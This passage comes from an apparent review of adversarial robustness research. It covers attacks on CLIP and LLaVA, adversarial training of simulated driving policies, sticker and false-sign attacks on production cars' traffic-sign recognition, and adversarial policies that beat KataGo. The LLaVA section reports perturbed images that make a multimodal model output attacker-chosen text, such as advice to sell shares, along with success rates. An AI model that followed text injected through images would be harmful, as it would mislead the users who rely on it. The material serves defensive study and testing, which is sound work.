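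But varied data alone is not enough to avoid those losses. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* replaced ImageNet with one million captioned web pictures, slightly fewer than ImageNet has, and kept CLIP's original training task. The smaller CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A still fell from 29.7 to 13.3 per cent, compared with 12.3 after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. On ObjectNet it fell from 33.3 to 22.4 per cent, compared with 21.5. Adding more web pictures steadily improved accuracy across the 14 other datasets, both with and without attacks, so quantity seems to matter as well as variety. One million pictures is far fewer than the billions of examples that ΔCLIP processed.

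Web-scale adversarial training does not work equally well on every dataset. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, ΔCLIP got 37.8 per cent right without an attack and 5.0 per cent with one. OpenAI's model got 61.4 per cent right without an attack, and FARE got 11.1 per cent right under attack. A shortage of satellite images on the web is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenCLIP also learned from web images and got 62.3 per cent right without an attack.

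### Language models that use these encoders

LLaVA is an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about pictures. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. In the table, the caption score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The last two columns give percentage accuracy on questions about pictures.

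| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, under attack | Answers, no attack | Answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Adversarial training on web pictures and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The encoder in the last row has the same design and size as OpenAI's, so size does not explain its advantage, although its training data was different. It lost about 4 points on captions and under 3 on answers, which supports the view that adversarial training on enough varied data lowers scores much less than brief fine-tuning does. The ImageNet-only encoder is smaller and was never trained on captions, so its poor results could have several causes.

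Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the combined model. When they started from the robust encoder, the training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and answer accuracy from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. When they started from ordinary CLIP, it cut the caption score on unattacked pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under attack fell to zero. Wang and colleagues had a similar failure with ordinary CLIP.

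An attacker can also use a picture to make a model write a chosen text, such as advice to sell one's shares. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Wang and colleagues succeeded every time against ordinary LLaVA and never against versions with TeCoA or FARE. At 16/255, they succeeded 27 per cent of the time with TeCoA, 65 per cent with FARE and 3 per cent with their own most robust model. They tested only six texts, each on ten pictures. They also warn that a low attack success rate can be misleading, because a model that ignores the picture is hard to control through it. At 4/255, the TeCoA version never wrote the attacker's text, but its captions scored only 65, compared with 121 for LLaVA with ΔCLIP.

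Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each picture before LLaVA processes it raised ordinary LLaVA's near-zero performance under attack to about the level of robust models, with little loss on unattacked pictures. This worked even when the attacker knew about the noise and searched for changes that would survive many random samples of it. But it did not work against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so it offers much weaker protection than the guarantee from randomized smoothing.

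Accuracy on unattacked images is a poor guide to how well these models resist attacks. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) compared LLaVA with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. They found that Llama was less accurate on unattacked images but lost less accuracy under attack.

Optimized changes can also fool commercial models whose parameters the attacker cannot see. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

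## Driving policies trained against adversarial traffic

The attacks on image-text models changed pixels, and most of the resulting pictures would never come from a camera. A driving policy is the trained program that turns what a car senses into steering, throttle and braking, and an attack on it can instead change how the other cars behave. If the attacker's cars may only do what human drivers occasionally do, the worst traffic a search can find also belongs to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. This gives adversarial training its best chance of helping with naturally rare inputs. In most simulated tests so far, policies trained this way crashed less often both under attack and in recorded traffic, though the gains varied a good deal.

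### Estimating rare crashes and searching for any crash

To estimate a crash rate, a tester can simulate dangerous traffic more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards, much as Uesato and colleagues did with their falling humanoid. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If D is natural traffic, Q is the traffic that the tester simulates and E is the policy's error set, the natural crash rate is

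$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in E]\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the tester simulates this on one drive in ten. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 simulated drives produce 50 such crashes, the estimate is 5 per million drives. Random testing would need about a million drives to see five.

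O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to six simulated cars on about 2 km of Californian highway, five of which imitated human drivers. They counted an event as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a threshold. The ideal Q would contain only the dangerous events, in their natural proportions, but writing it down requires already knowing the answer. The researchers approximated it by repeatedly simulating a batch of drives and shifting Q towards the most dangerous 1 per cent. Under the final Q, the other cars tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster.

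The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing and helped most with the rarest ones. With 100,000 simulations, it reduced the standard error from 14 per million to 9 per million for an event with a probability of roughly 1 in 80,000, but did not reduce it for an event with a probability of nearly 0.2 per cent.

O'Kelly and colleagues describe falsification as "simply finding any crash". A falsification test ignores D(x), so it doesn't show how likely a crash is, and engineers cannot tell which crashes to deal with first. An unrestricted search could also keep returning crashes that no driver could avoid, which would be a problem for training.

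### Closed-loop adversarial training

In *CAT* (Closed-loop Adversarial Training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a search that stays close to natural traffic and is fast enough to repeat throughout training. They took 500 nine-second recordings of complicated traffic from a public dataset released by the robotaxi company Waymo. A simulator replays each recording with the policy driving one of the cars.

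A forecasting model trained on real traffic looks at the first second of the recording and proposes 32 paths that one other car, the opponent, might take. It also gives each path a probability. CAT compares every path with the policy's last five drives in the same scene and picks the path with the highest value of

$$P(\text{path}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{path})$$

The policy then drives against that path and learns from the result by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Its new drive replaces the oldest of the five, so the search adapts as the policy changes. Generating a scene takes a few seconds at most, compared with two or three minutes for an earlier method.

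Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 of the scenes and tested them on the other 100. The table gives percentages. "Fixed attacks" are opponent paths that the researchers designed before training to attack the recorded driver instead of the policy.

| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in CAT traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9 | 43.3 | 72.9 |
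| Rule-based attacks | 15.6 | 30.3 | 62.4 |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2 | 37.0 | 68.9 |
| CAT | 13.4 | 28.2 | 72.5 |

CAT lowered the crash rate by about a third in both kinds of traffic, and the policy completed almost as much of its route as before. Training against fixed attacks reduced the crash rate by less than half as much. Training against rule-based attacks, which bend the opponent's path to intercept the policy's car, also prevented many crashes, but it made the policy so cautious that it completed 10 percentage points less of its route.

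### How ADV-0 chooses its traffic

CAT's opponent aims only to cause collisions, and its forecasting model stays the same throughout training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) changes both in a method called ADV-0. Its adversary tries to lower the policy's return, the total reward over a drive. The policy earns reward for progress and speed, gains 10 points for arriving and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road. The adversary can therefore also expose a policy that stalls at a junction or swerves off the road. In one test, 21 per cent of ADV-0's attacks caused a failure without a crash, compared with 8 per cent of attacks chosen only to cause collisions.

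In theory, the adversary should pick the opponent's path y with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{nat}}(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

where P_nat is the path's probability in natural traffic, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. Suppose the opponent naturally stays in its lane 99 per cent of the time, giving the policy a return of 50, and cuts in 1 per cent of the time, giving a return of 20. At τ = 10, the adversary cuts in 17 per cent of the time, and at τ = 5 it does so 80 per cent of the time. A path that never occurs in natural traffic keeps a probability of zero, however much harm it would do.

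The formula is the solution to a trade-off. The adversary lowers the expected return but pays τ for each unit of divergence from natural traffic, measured as

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, P_{\text{nat}}) = \sum_y P_{\text{adv}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{adv}}(y)}{P_{\text{nat}}(y)}$$

Like the ideal importance sampler, this adversary multiplies the natural probabilities by a factor that depends on danger. The sampler's factor is either 0 or 1, while the adversary's rises gradually with the harm done.

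In practice, ADV-0 only approximates the formula. As in CAT, a forecasting model proposes 32 paths, and a quick geometric calculation estimates the return the policy would get against each. ADV-0 then compares pairs of paths and adjusts the forecasting model to make the more harmful path in each pair more likely, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model. Developers use the same technique to tune language models on human preferences. The adjustments to the forecasting model continue as the policy improves. They raised the share of scenes that came very close to a collision from 54 to 69 per cent, and the share with rare patterns of movement from 14 to 25 per cent.

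### Tests in recorded and adversarial traffic

The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, again on 400 scenes, and tested them on 100 new ones. The table shows the average crash rate in per cent. SAGE is another method of generating dangerous traffic, and it was not used to train any of the policies.

| Training traffic | Recorded | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based |
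|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Training with ADV-0 lowered the crash rate by nearly a quarter both in recorded traffic and against its own adversary. Unlike adversarially trained image classifiers, these policies did not perform worse in ordinary conditions. They completed 74 per cent of the route in recorded traffic, compared with 69 per cent for policies trained on recordings. The gains against CAT and SAGE are weaker evidence of general robustness because those adversaries build on the same kind of forecasting model as ADV-0. Recorded and rule-based traffic is a more independent test.

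ADV-0's effect varied widely between the algorithms behind this average. In recorded traffic, it lowered the crash rate from 21.7 to 13.0 per cent with one algorithm but only from 18.0 to 17.7 with another. With TD3, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues had used, ADV-0's crash rate was 18.7 per cent, higher than CAT's 16.0. The policies also drive poorly by ordinary standards. Even under the method with the best average, they crashed in about one nine-second scene in six, although the scenes are unusually complicated and the recorded cars do not react to the policy's car.

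The researchers also used ADV-0 to fine-tune two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART, which had learned by imitating human drivers. Their crash rates under attack fell by about 12 points, from 42 to 29 per cent for PlanTF and from 46 to 34 for SMART. In recorded traffic, the rates fell by only about 2 points, from 22.0 to 19.9 per cent for PlanTF and from 25.5 to 23.0 for SMART. Some of this small gain may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the adversarial traffic. The researchers did not check this by fine-tuning the planners on recorded traffic alone.

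The adversary has to keep changing during training. In one experiment with TD3, the researchers trained an adversary once against the initial policy and then left it fixed. Averaged over the five kinds of traffic, the resulting policies crashed in 37.8 per cent of scenes, compared with 34.4 per cent for policies trained without any adversary and 25.5 per cent for those trained with ADV-0.

### Rare scenes from real recordings

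A more direct test of transfer uses rare situations that no adversary produced. The researchers searched 500 further recordings for four kinds of scene: a collision less than 0.4 seconds away, two vehicles crossing the same spot within a second of each other, harsh braking or jerky movement, and unusual patterns of movement. They then ran the policies in these scenes, once with other cars that reacted and once with cars that followed their recorded paths. A near miss means coming within half a metre or one second of a collision without colliding.

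| Training traffic | Near misses, reacting cars (%) | Near misses, recorded paths (%) | Average shortest time to collision, reacting cars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 89.5 | 85.1 | 0.59 |
| Rule-based attacks | 74.5 | 68.8 | 0.86 |
| CAT | 83.0 | 75.4 | 0.83 |
| ADV-0 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 0.99 |

All three kinds of adversarial training reduced near misses, and ADV-0 reduced them most. In the scenes with unusual movement, the rate of near misses with reacting cars fell from 81.5 to 58.6 per cent, so the benefit extended beyond the near-collisions that adversaries typically create.

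The near-miss rate excludes actual crashes, so a policy could in principle lower it by crashing instead, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives no crash rate for these scenes. Crashes are unlikely to explain the result, because the ADV-0 policies also kept a longer time to collision and spent 34 per cent of the time, rather than 70, in situations where only very hard braking could prevent a crash. But the samples are small, apparently only about 16 to 37 scenes in each of the four groups.

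None of these policies drove a real car. The simulator gave them distances to nearby objects and other simple measurements, so the tests don't cover perception failures. CAT's opponents were always vehicles, and Zhang and colleagues leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

Adversarial training did less well in a different simulator. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that handles images and text, to create dangerous traffic. They assigned a nearby car a manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly or cutting in, and Gemini edited the car's predicted path to match. They then smoothed the path so that a real car could follow it. They trained policies in one simulated town, tested them in three, and compared them with policies trained by CAT and by VLM-RL, whose set-up they had largely adopted.

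Averaged over the three towns, VILTA's policies crashed on 34 per cent of drives in dangerous traffic and 21 per cent in normal traffic. The rates were 48 and 25 per cent for VLM-RL, and 57 and 29 per cent for CAT. In both kinds of traffic, CAT did worse than VLM-RL in two of the three towns. The reported rates and their spread are consistent with about 30 drives for each method in each setting, so many of the differences amount to a few crashes. Still, CAT's success on the Waymo recordings does not guarantee success elsewhere.

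### How strong the adversary should be

In ADV-0, policies trained with the temperature near zero, where the adversary always picked the most harmful path available, did worse than policies trained at τ = 0.1. The paper suggests that such an adversary overwhelms the policy early in training, before it has learned to drive. Policies also did worse at τ = 5, because the adversary then behaved almost randomly and seldom exposed a weakness.

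Even at the moderate setting of τ = 0.1, a one-point difference in return makes one path about 22,000 times more likely than another, unless the researchers rescaled the returns first. Without rescaling, the adversary would still choose almost entirely among the most harmful paths, and the randomness would matter mainly when several were about equally harmful.

The rule-based attacks support the same conclusion. They made a policy trained on recordings crash in 70 per cent of scenes, while ADV-0's attacks did so in 41 per cent. But policies trained against the rule-based attacks crashed more often than ADV-0's policies in every kind of traffic, including rule-based traffic (27.9 per cent compared with 21.7 per cent). A policy may learn little beyond general caution from an opponent that cuts in regardless of what human drivers do.

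### A guarantee that is too weak to use

The ADV-0 researchers also prove a lower limit on the policy's return in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

J_adv is the return in adversarial traffic, V_max is the highest possible return, and KL is the average divergence of the adversary from natural traffic. Each time step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ. In the experiments γ was 0.99, so the fraction equals 140.

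If returns lie between 0 and V_max, the guarantee is empty once the penalty reaches V_max, which happens at a divergence of 1/140², or about 0.00005. In the example of the car that cuts in 1 per cent of the time, an adversary within that limit could make it cut in at most 1.1 per cent of the time. ADV-0's attacks caused crashes in 40.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 12.5 per cent for paths drawn from the unmodified forecasting model. A change that large requires a divergence of at least 0.25, at which the penalty is about 70 times V_max.

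The penalty is huge partly because the proof counts the divergence at every time step, even though ADV-0 picks the opponent's path only once per scene. The proof also treats the forecasting model's traffic as real traffic. It therefore covers average driving, which is easier than driving against a successful adversary, and does not directly cover the long tail.

### Why the gains can carry over

A simpler argument makes transfer to rare situations plausible. If the adversary really found the worst traffic within some limit on divergence from natural traffic, the policy would do at least as well in any other traffic within that limit. Traffic made up entirely of one kind of event, with natural probability q, has a divergence of ln(1/q), so a limit of about 6.9 would include every kind of event that makes up at least a thousandth of natural traffic. A policy that did well against such an adversary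 would also do well in each of those situations, even without separate training on each.

Sharp braking by another car in front of the policy's car is the same event whether an adversarial search or a distracted driver caused it. Pixel attacks lack this link between adversarial and natural inputs, because the altered images have practically no chance of occurring naturally.

ADV-0 only partly meets the conditions of this argument. Its quick calculation picked the most harmful of the 32 paths 61 per cent of the time, and the harmful path may not have been among the 32. ADV-0 also controls only one opponent. An event to which the forecasting model assigns zero probability, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, lies outside any limit on divergence, so training against this adversary gives no reason to expect the policy to handle it well.

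### Training on hard natural scenes

There is very little evidence of transfer in the other direction, from robustness on naturally rare inputs to robustness against adversarial search. One way to test this would be to train one policy on randomly chosen recordings and another on an equal number of hard ones, such as the near-collisions in the mined test set, and then run a new search against each. None of these driving studies did this.

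The closest evidence comes from the policies trained only on recorded traffic. The researchers selected the 400 training scenes for complex interactions between vehicles, so they were harder than typical driving. The policies still crashed in 37.4 per cent of ADV-0's scenes, so training on fairly hard natural traffic left many weaknesses that a search could find. No policy was trained on easier recordings for comparison, so the results don't show whether the harder scenes helped at all.

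Hard recordings may help more in driving than they did with photographs. The network that Kindermans and Staats trained on drawings of curved lines held up well when the search could only produce drawings that the original program might have made. An adversary confined to believable traffic is similarly restricted, so enough hard recordings might eventually cover most of what it can do. Four hundred scenes are far too few to test that.

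## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

The simulated driving policies received the distances to nearby objects directly. A real car has to work out much of this from its cameras, which also read traffic signs. Since 2017, researchers have shown that printed patterns can stop a detector from recognising a stop sign, but they mostly tested research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on production cars, and 28 of their 30 tests had no effect.

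### Thirty tests on four cars

The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign. They chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, and rebuilt them because none of the code was public. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so the researchers optimised the stickers against two public detectors and hoped the cars would make the same mistakes. With three attacks, two detectors and five combinations, there were 30 tests.

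The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on a car park roof in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

The cars recognised unaltered signs every time. Two of the attacks hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs, though that car always read the speed limit. No other test produced a success, so the overall success rate was 6.7 per cent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent on detectors other than the one attacked. Results on research models poorly predicted results on cars. One attack with a reported rate of 89.8 per cent never worked on a car, while another with a rate of 18.9 per cent hid the stop sign every time in one of its tests.

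Wang and colleagues ran each test only three times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. Nobody searched for stickers that would fool these particular cars, and an attacker who bought one of the cars and kept adjusting the stickers might do much better.

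### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation lay outside the detector. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps an object in memory for less than 3 seconds. The researchers call the longer memory spatial memorization, meaning that the system stores the sign with its location and keeps it until the car has passed.

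They point out that the memory suits the way signs work. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and a stop sign matters until the car reaches it. They do not discuss whether manufacturers also wanted the memory to cope with interruptions, such as a lorry blocking the view. It probably helps with those either way, since the camera loses sight of the sign whether a lorry blocks it or a researcher removes it.

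Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks. The one car without it withstood all six of its tests, and the only car that the stickers fooled has it. The stickers may have been poorly suited to most of the cars' detectors.

### The odds of hiding a sign and of showing a false one

Suppose a car normally recognises a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to read and store it. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) stretches of road, each long enough for one reading. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car with memory has to succeed in every stretch. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed in only one. Wang and colleagues turn this into two estimates of success, SysHA for hiding a sign and SysAA for making a false one appear:

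$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{m/n}$$

The researchers measured the attack in n equal ranges of distance, and f^i is the share of video frames in which the attack works in range i. The exponent m/n adjusts for the difference between the number of ranges measured and the number of readings the car can make.

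A car that takes 0.45 seconds to read a sign covers about 6 metres per reading at 30 miles per hour, so it gets five readings of a sign visible from 30 metres. A hiding attack must work on all five, so one that works 80 per cent of the time on each reading succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A false sign has to work only once, so one that works just 20 per cent of the time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Driving slowly widens the gap. At 5 miles per hour the car would get about 30 readings and the hiding attack would succeed about once in 800 approaches, so the tests on the car park roof were especially hard for hiding attacks.

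The estimates change the ranking of published attacks, even when the attacker has full access to the detector. One attack hid a stop sign in every frame from more than 25 metres away but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8 per cent, but its SysHA, averaged over ordinary speeds and a range of reading times, was only 6.6 per cent. Another method's hiding version worked in 87 per cent of frames and its false-sign version in roughly a third as many. With memory taken into account, the hiding version succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the false-sign version 88 per cent.

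Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. If a sticker fools a detector either throughout the approach or not at all, the extra readings make no difference. The two successful attacks on the real car seem to fit this pattern, because they had to keep working throughout a slow approach and did so three times out of three. The formulas therefore probably exaggerate the effect of memory for some attacks.

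The same arithmetic applies when there is no attacker. If glare makes the camera miss a sign in 20 per cent of stretches, independently, a car with five chances to see the sign misses it all five times only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if the camera misreads an advertisement as a sign in 1 per cent of stretches, the car ends up with a false sign 4.9 per cent of the time over five stretches. Memory makes missed signs rarer and false signs more common, whether chance or an attacker causes the error. In this case, protection against ordinary failures carries over to attacks, but only to those that cause the same kind of error.

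In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove two production cars past false signs, printed to resemble artwork or logos. The cars displayed a false speed limit or a false warning about children crossing in 97 per cent of runs. The researchers cleared the cars' memory between runs so that an earlier success could not inflate later results. The formulas predict this result, but the cars, signs and methods all differ from those in the hiding tests, so memory may not explain the difference in results.

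A false sign also has to be recognised early enough to affect the driving. In a simulator, the false stop signs from Ma and colleagues made a car stop in all ten runs. Older false signs never did, mainly because the car recognised them only at short range. The most effective of three defences that filter suspicious images still let 44 per cent of attacks through, and left the detector able to recognise only 4 per cent of real signs. This filter would help even less in a car that remembers signs, because a false sign with a 44 per cent chance of getting through in each of five independent stretches would get through at least once 94 per cent of the time.

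### Weather, camera faults and attacks on the same models

Researchers can't look inside production systems, so they compare natural and adversarial failures on open models. Many of these combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects. The table compares two that process the camera images with the same kind of network. BEVFormer builds a bird's-eye view and uses information from earlier frames, while DETR3D does neither. The scores are average precision out of 100. Each patch is an optimised pattern covering 2 per cent of an object's area in the image.

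| Condition | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| Motion blur | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| Night | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| New patch for every object in every frame | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| One patch for each category of object | 26.1 | 30.9 |

BEVFormer was more robust to blur and darkness but less robust to patches made separately for each frame. Zhu and colleagues found that one attack on BEVFormer created activity in empty parts of its map, which the detector then reported as objects. Mapping the whole area seems to help when an image is poor, but it also gives an attacker more places to put false objects. BEVFormer was again more robust when a single patch had to work on every object of a category. The researchers think this may be because it uses earlier frames, which would make it a second case of memory helping against an attack that has to work repeatedly.

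Adding lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, helped against both kinds of failure. Among detectors that combine lidar with cameras, the one that did best under attack lost less than one point to motion blur. Patches covering 5 per cent of each object lowered its score from 67.2 to 55.6, while every camera-only detector fell below 9. However, the patches changed only the camera images, and a combined detector has less protection if an attacker can also alter the lidar data.

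Adversarial search can also use blur and colour changes. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for the most harmful colour shift, image shift or motion blur for each frame. The precision of BEVDet, a detector that had shown considerable resistance to random corruptions in earlier tests, fell from 0.30 to zero under each of the three.

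Random search was enough to cause most of this damage. On five sample frames, another detector correctly located an average of 38.4 objects per frame in unaltered images and about 36 with motion blur at fixed settings. With the worst of up to 2,000 randomly chosen blurs, it located 23.6, and with a directed search it located 21.4. A test that reports average performance under random blur would miss nearly all of this loss. However, the search could blur each of the car's six cameras in a different direction, which would rarely happen in ordinary driving, so some of these failures may be almost impossible to encounter by chance.

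Bad weather can impair a detector more than an adversarial attack does. In the driving simulator used for *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a camera-based detector had an average precision of 0.86 over six traffic scenes. This fell to 0.20 in snow, compared with 0.37 under a one-step attack and 0.61 under a multi-step attack. A multi-step attack should normally do more damage than a one-step attack with the same budget, so the attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. The researchers also chose the severity of the snow. With lighter snow or a better search, the order could easily reverse.

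In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) built an add-on to correct for faulty camera data. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then uses the prediction to decide which parts of the new camera data to rely on. They trained it on fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack, and tested it on five problems absent from training. On these, the add-on raised BEVFormer's average score for marking out vehicles on the map from 24.6 to 39.5, compared with 47.0 on unaltered pictures. The score with the add-on was 38.9 in snow and 39.7 under a new type of attack.

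Training included both natural faults and attacks, so the result does not show that training on one protects against the other. Zhuo and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new attacks against the repaired system, and an attacker who knew about the add-on could try to corrupt the prediction as well. Even without an attacker, a prediction based on the past cannot include a car that has just pulled out of a side street. To detect that car, the system still depends on the current pictures, which may be corrupted.

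## Superhuman Go programs and positions that ordinary play almost never reaches

Attacks on photo classifiers and traffic-sign readers often use stickers or altered pixels that would hardly ever occur by chance, whereas an attacker in the board game Go can only play legal moves. The best Go programs are far better than nearly all human players, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won by steering KataGo into positions that ordinary players almost never reach.

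### Learning by self-play

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses these numbers to search through possible continuations before it moves. Go programmers measure the amount of search in "visits". Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search and its win estimates closer to the actual results of the games.

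Every game of self-play has an opponent that is trying to win, so it resembles adversarial training. Let W(a, b) be the probability that program a beats program b, with colours assigned at random and no draws. A program that no opponent could exploit would satisfy

$$\min_b W(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No Go program can guarantee winning more than half its games against every opponent, because it wins only half against an exact copy of itself. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that guarantees winning half.

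In practice, self-play only tests a program against opponents very similar to itself. If KataGo's network wrongly evaluates some kind of position as safe, so does its opponent's. Neither program chooses moves in order to reach such positions, so training produces few examples that would correct the mistake.

Patterns that are rare in normal games can cause errors even without an attacker. One such pattern is *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures some of the opponent's stones in return. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a network that badly misjudged positions in a problem containing this pattern, and suggests that the network's training data had too few examples of it. KataGo's developers have also used hand-made positions to correct a known weakness in a complicated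 opening, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues' adversary learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo. It could not see the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random parameters and played early versions of KataGo first. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

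The first adversary got KataGo to end the game by passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. After a hand-written rule was added to limit when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule. It won every game when KataGo used no search. With the rule switched off again, the adversary won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At a million visits it won 82 per cent, and at 10 million it won 72 per cent. The last two figures come from only 50 games each and could be off by more than ten points, but they show that more search weakened the attack without stopping it. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

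In what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring and wins. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

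The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles should become less common in games like Go as players improve.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, had far more success with the attack. After learning it from the adversary's games, the researcher won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server, without help from a computer.

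He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, the human receives the extra stones. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July 2026 match in which the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Shin won the deciding game by playing quietly for territory. Observers had thought even one win would be a success for him.

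### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from hand-made cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo at 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

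In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that it might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

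The table shows the adversaries' win rates. "Familiar" means that the program's training included that adversary or positions from its games.

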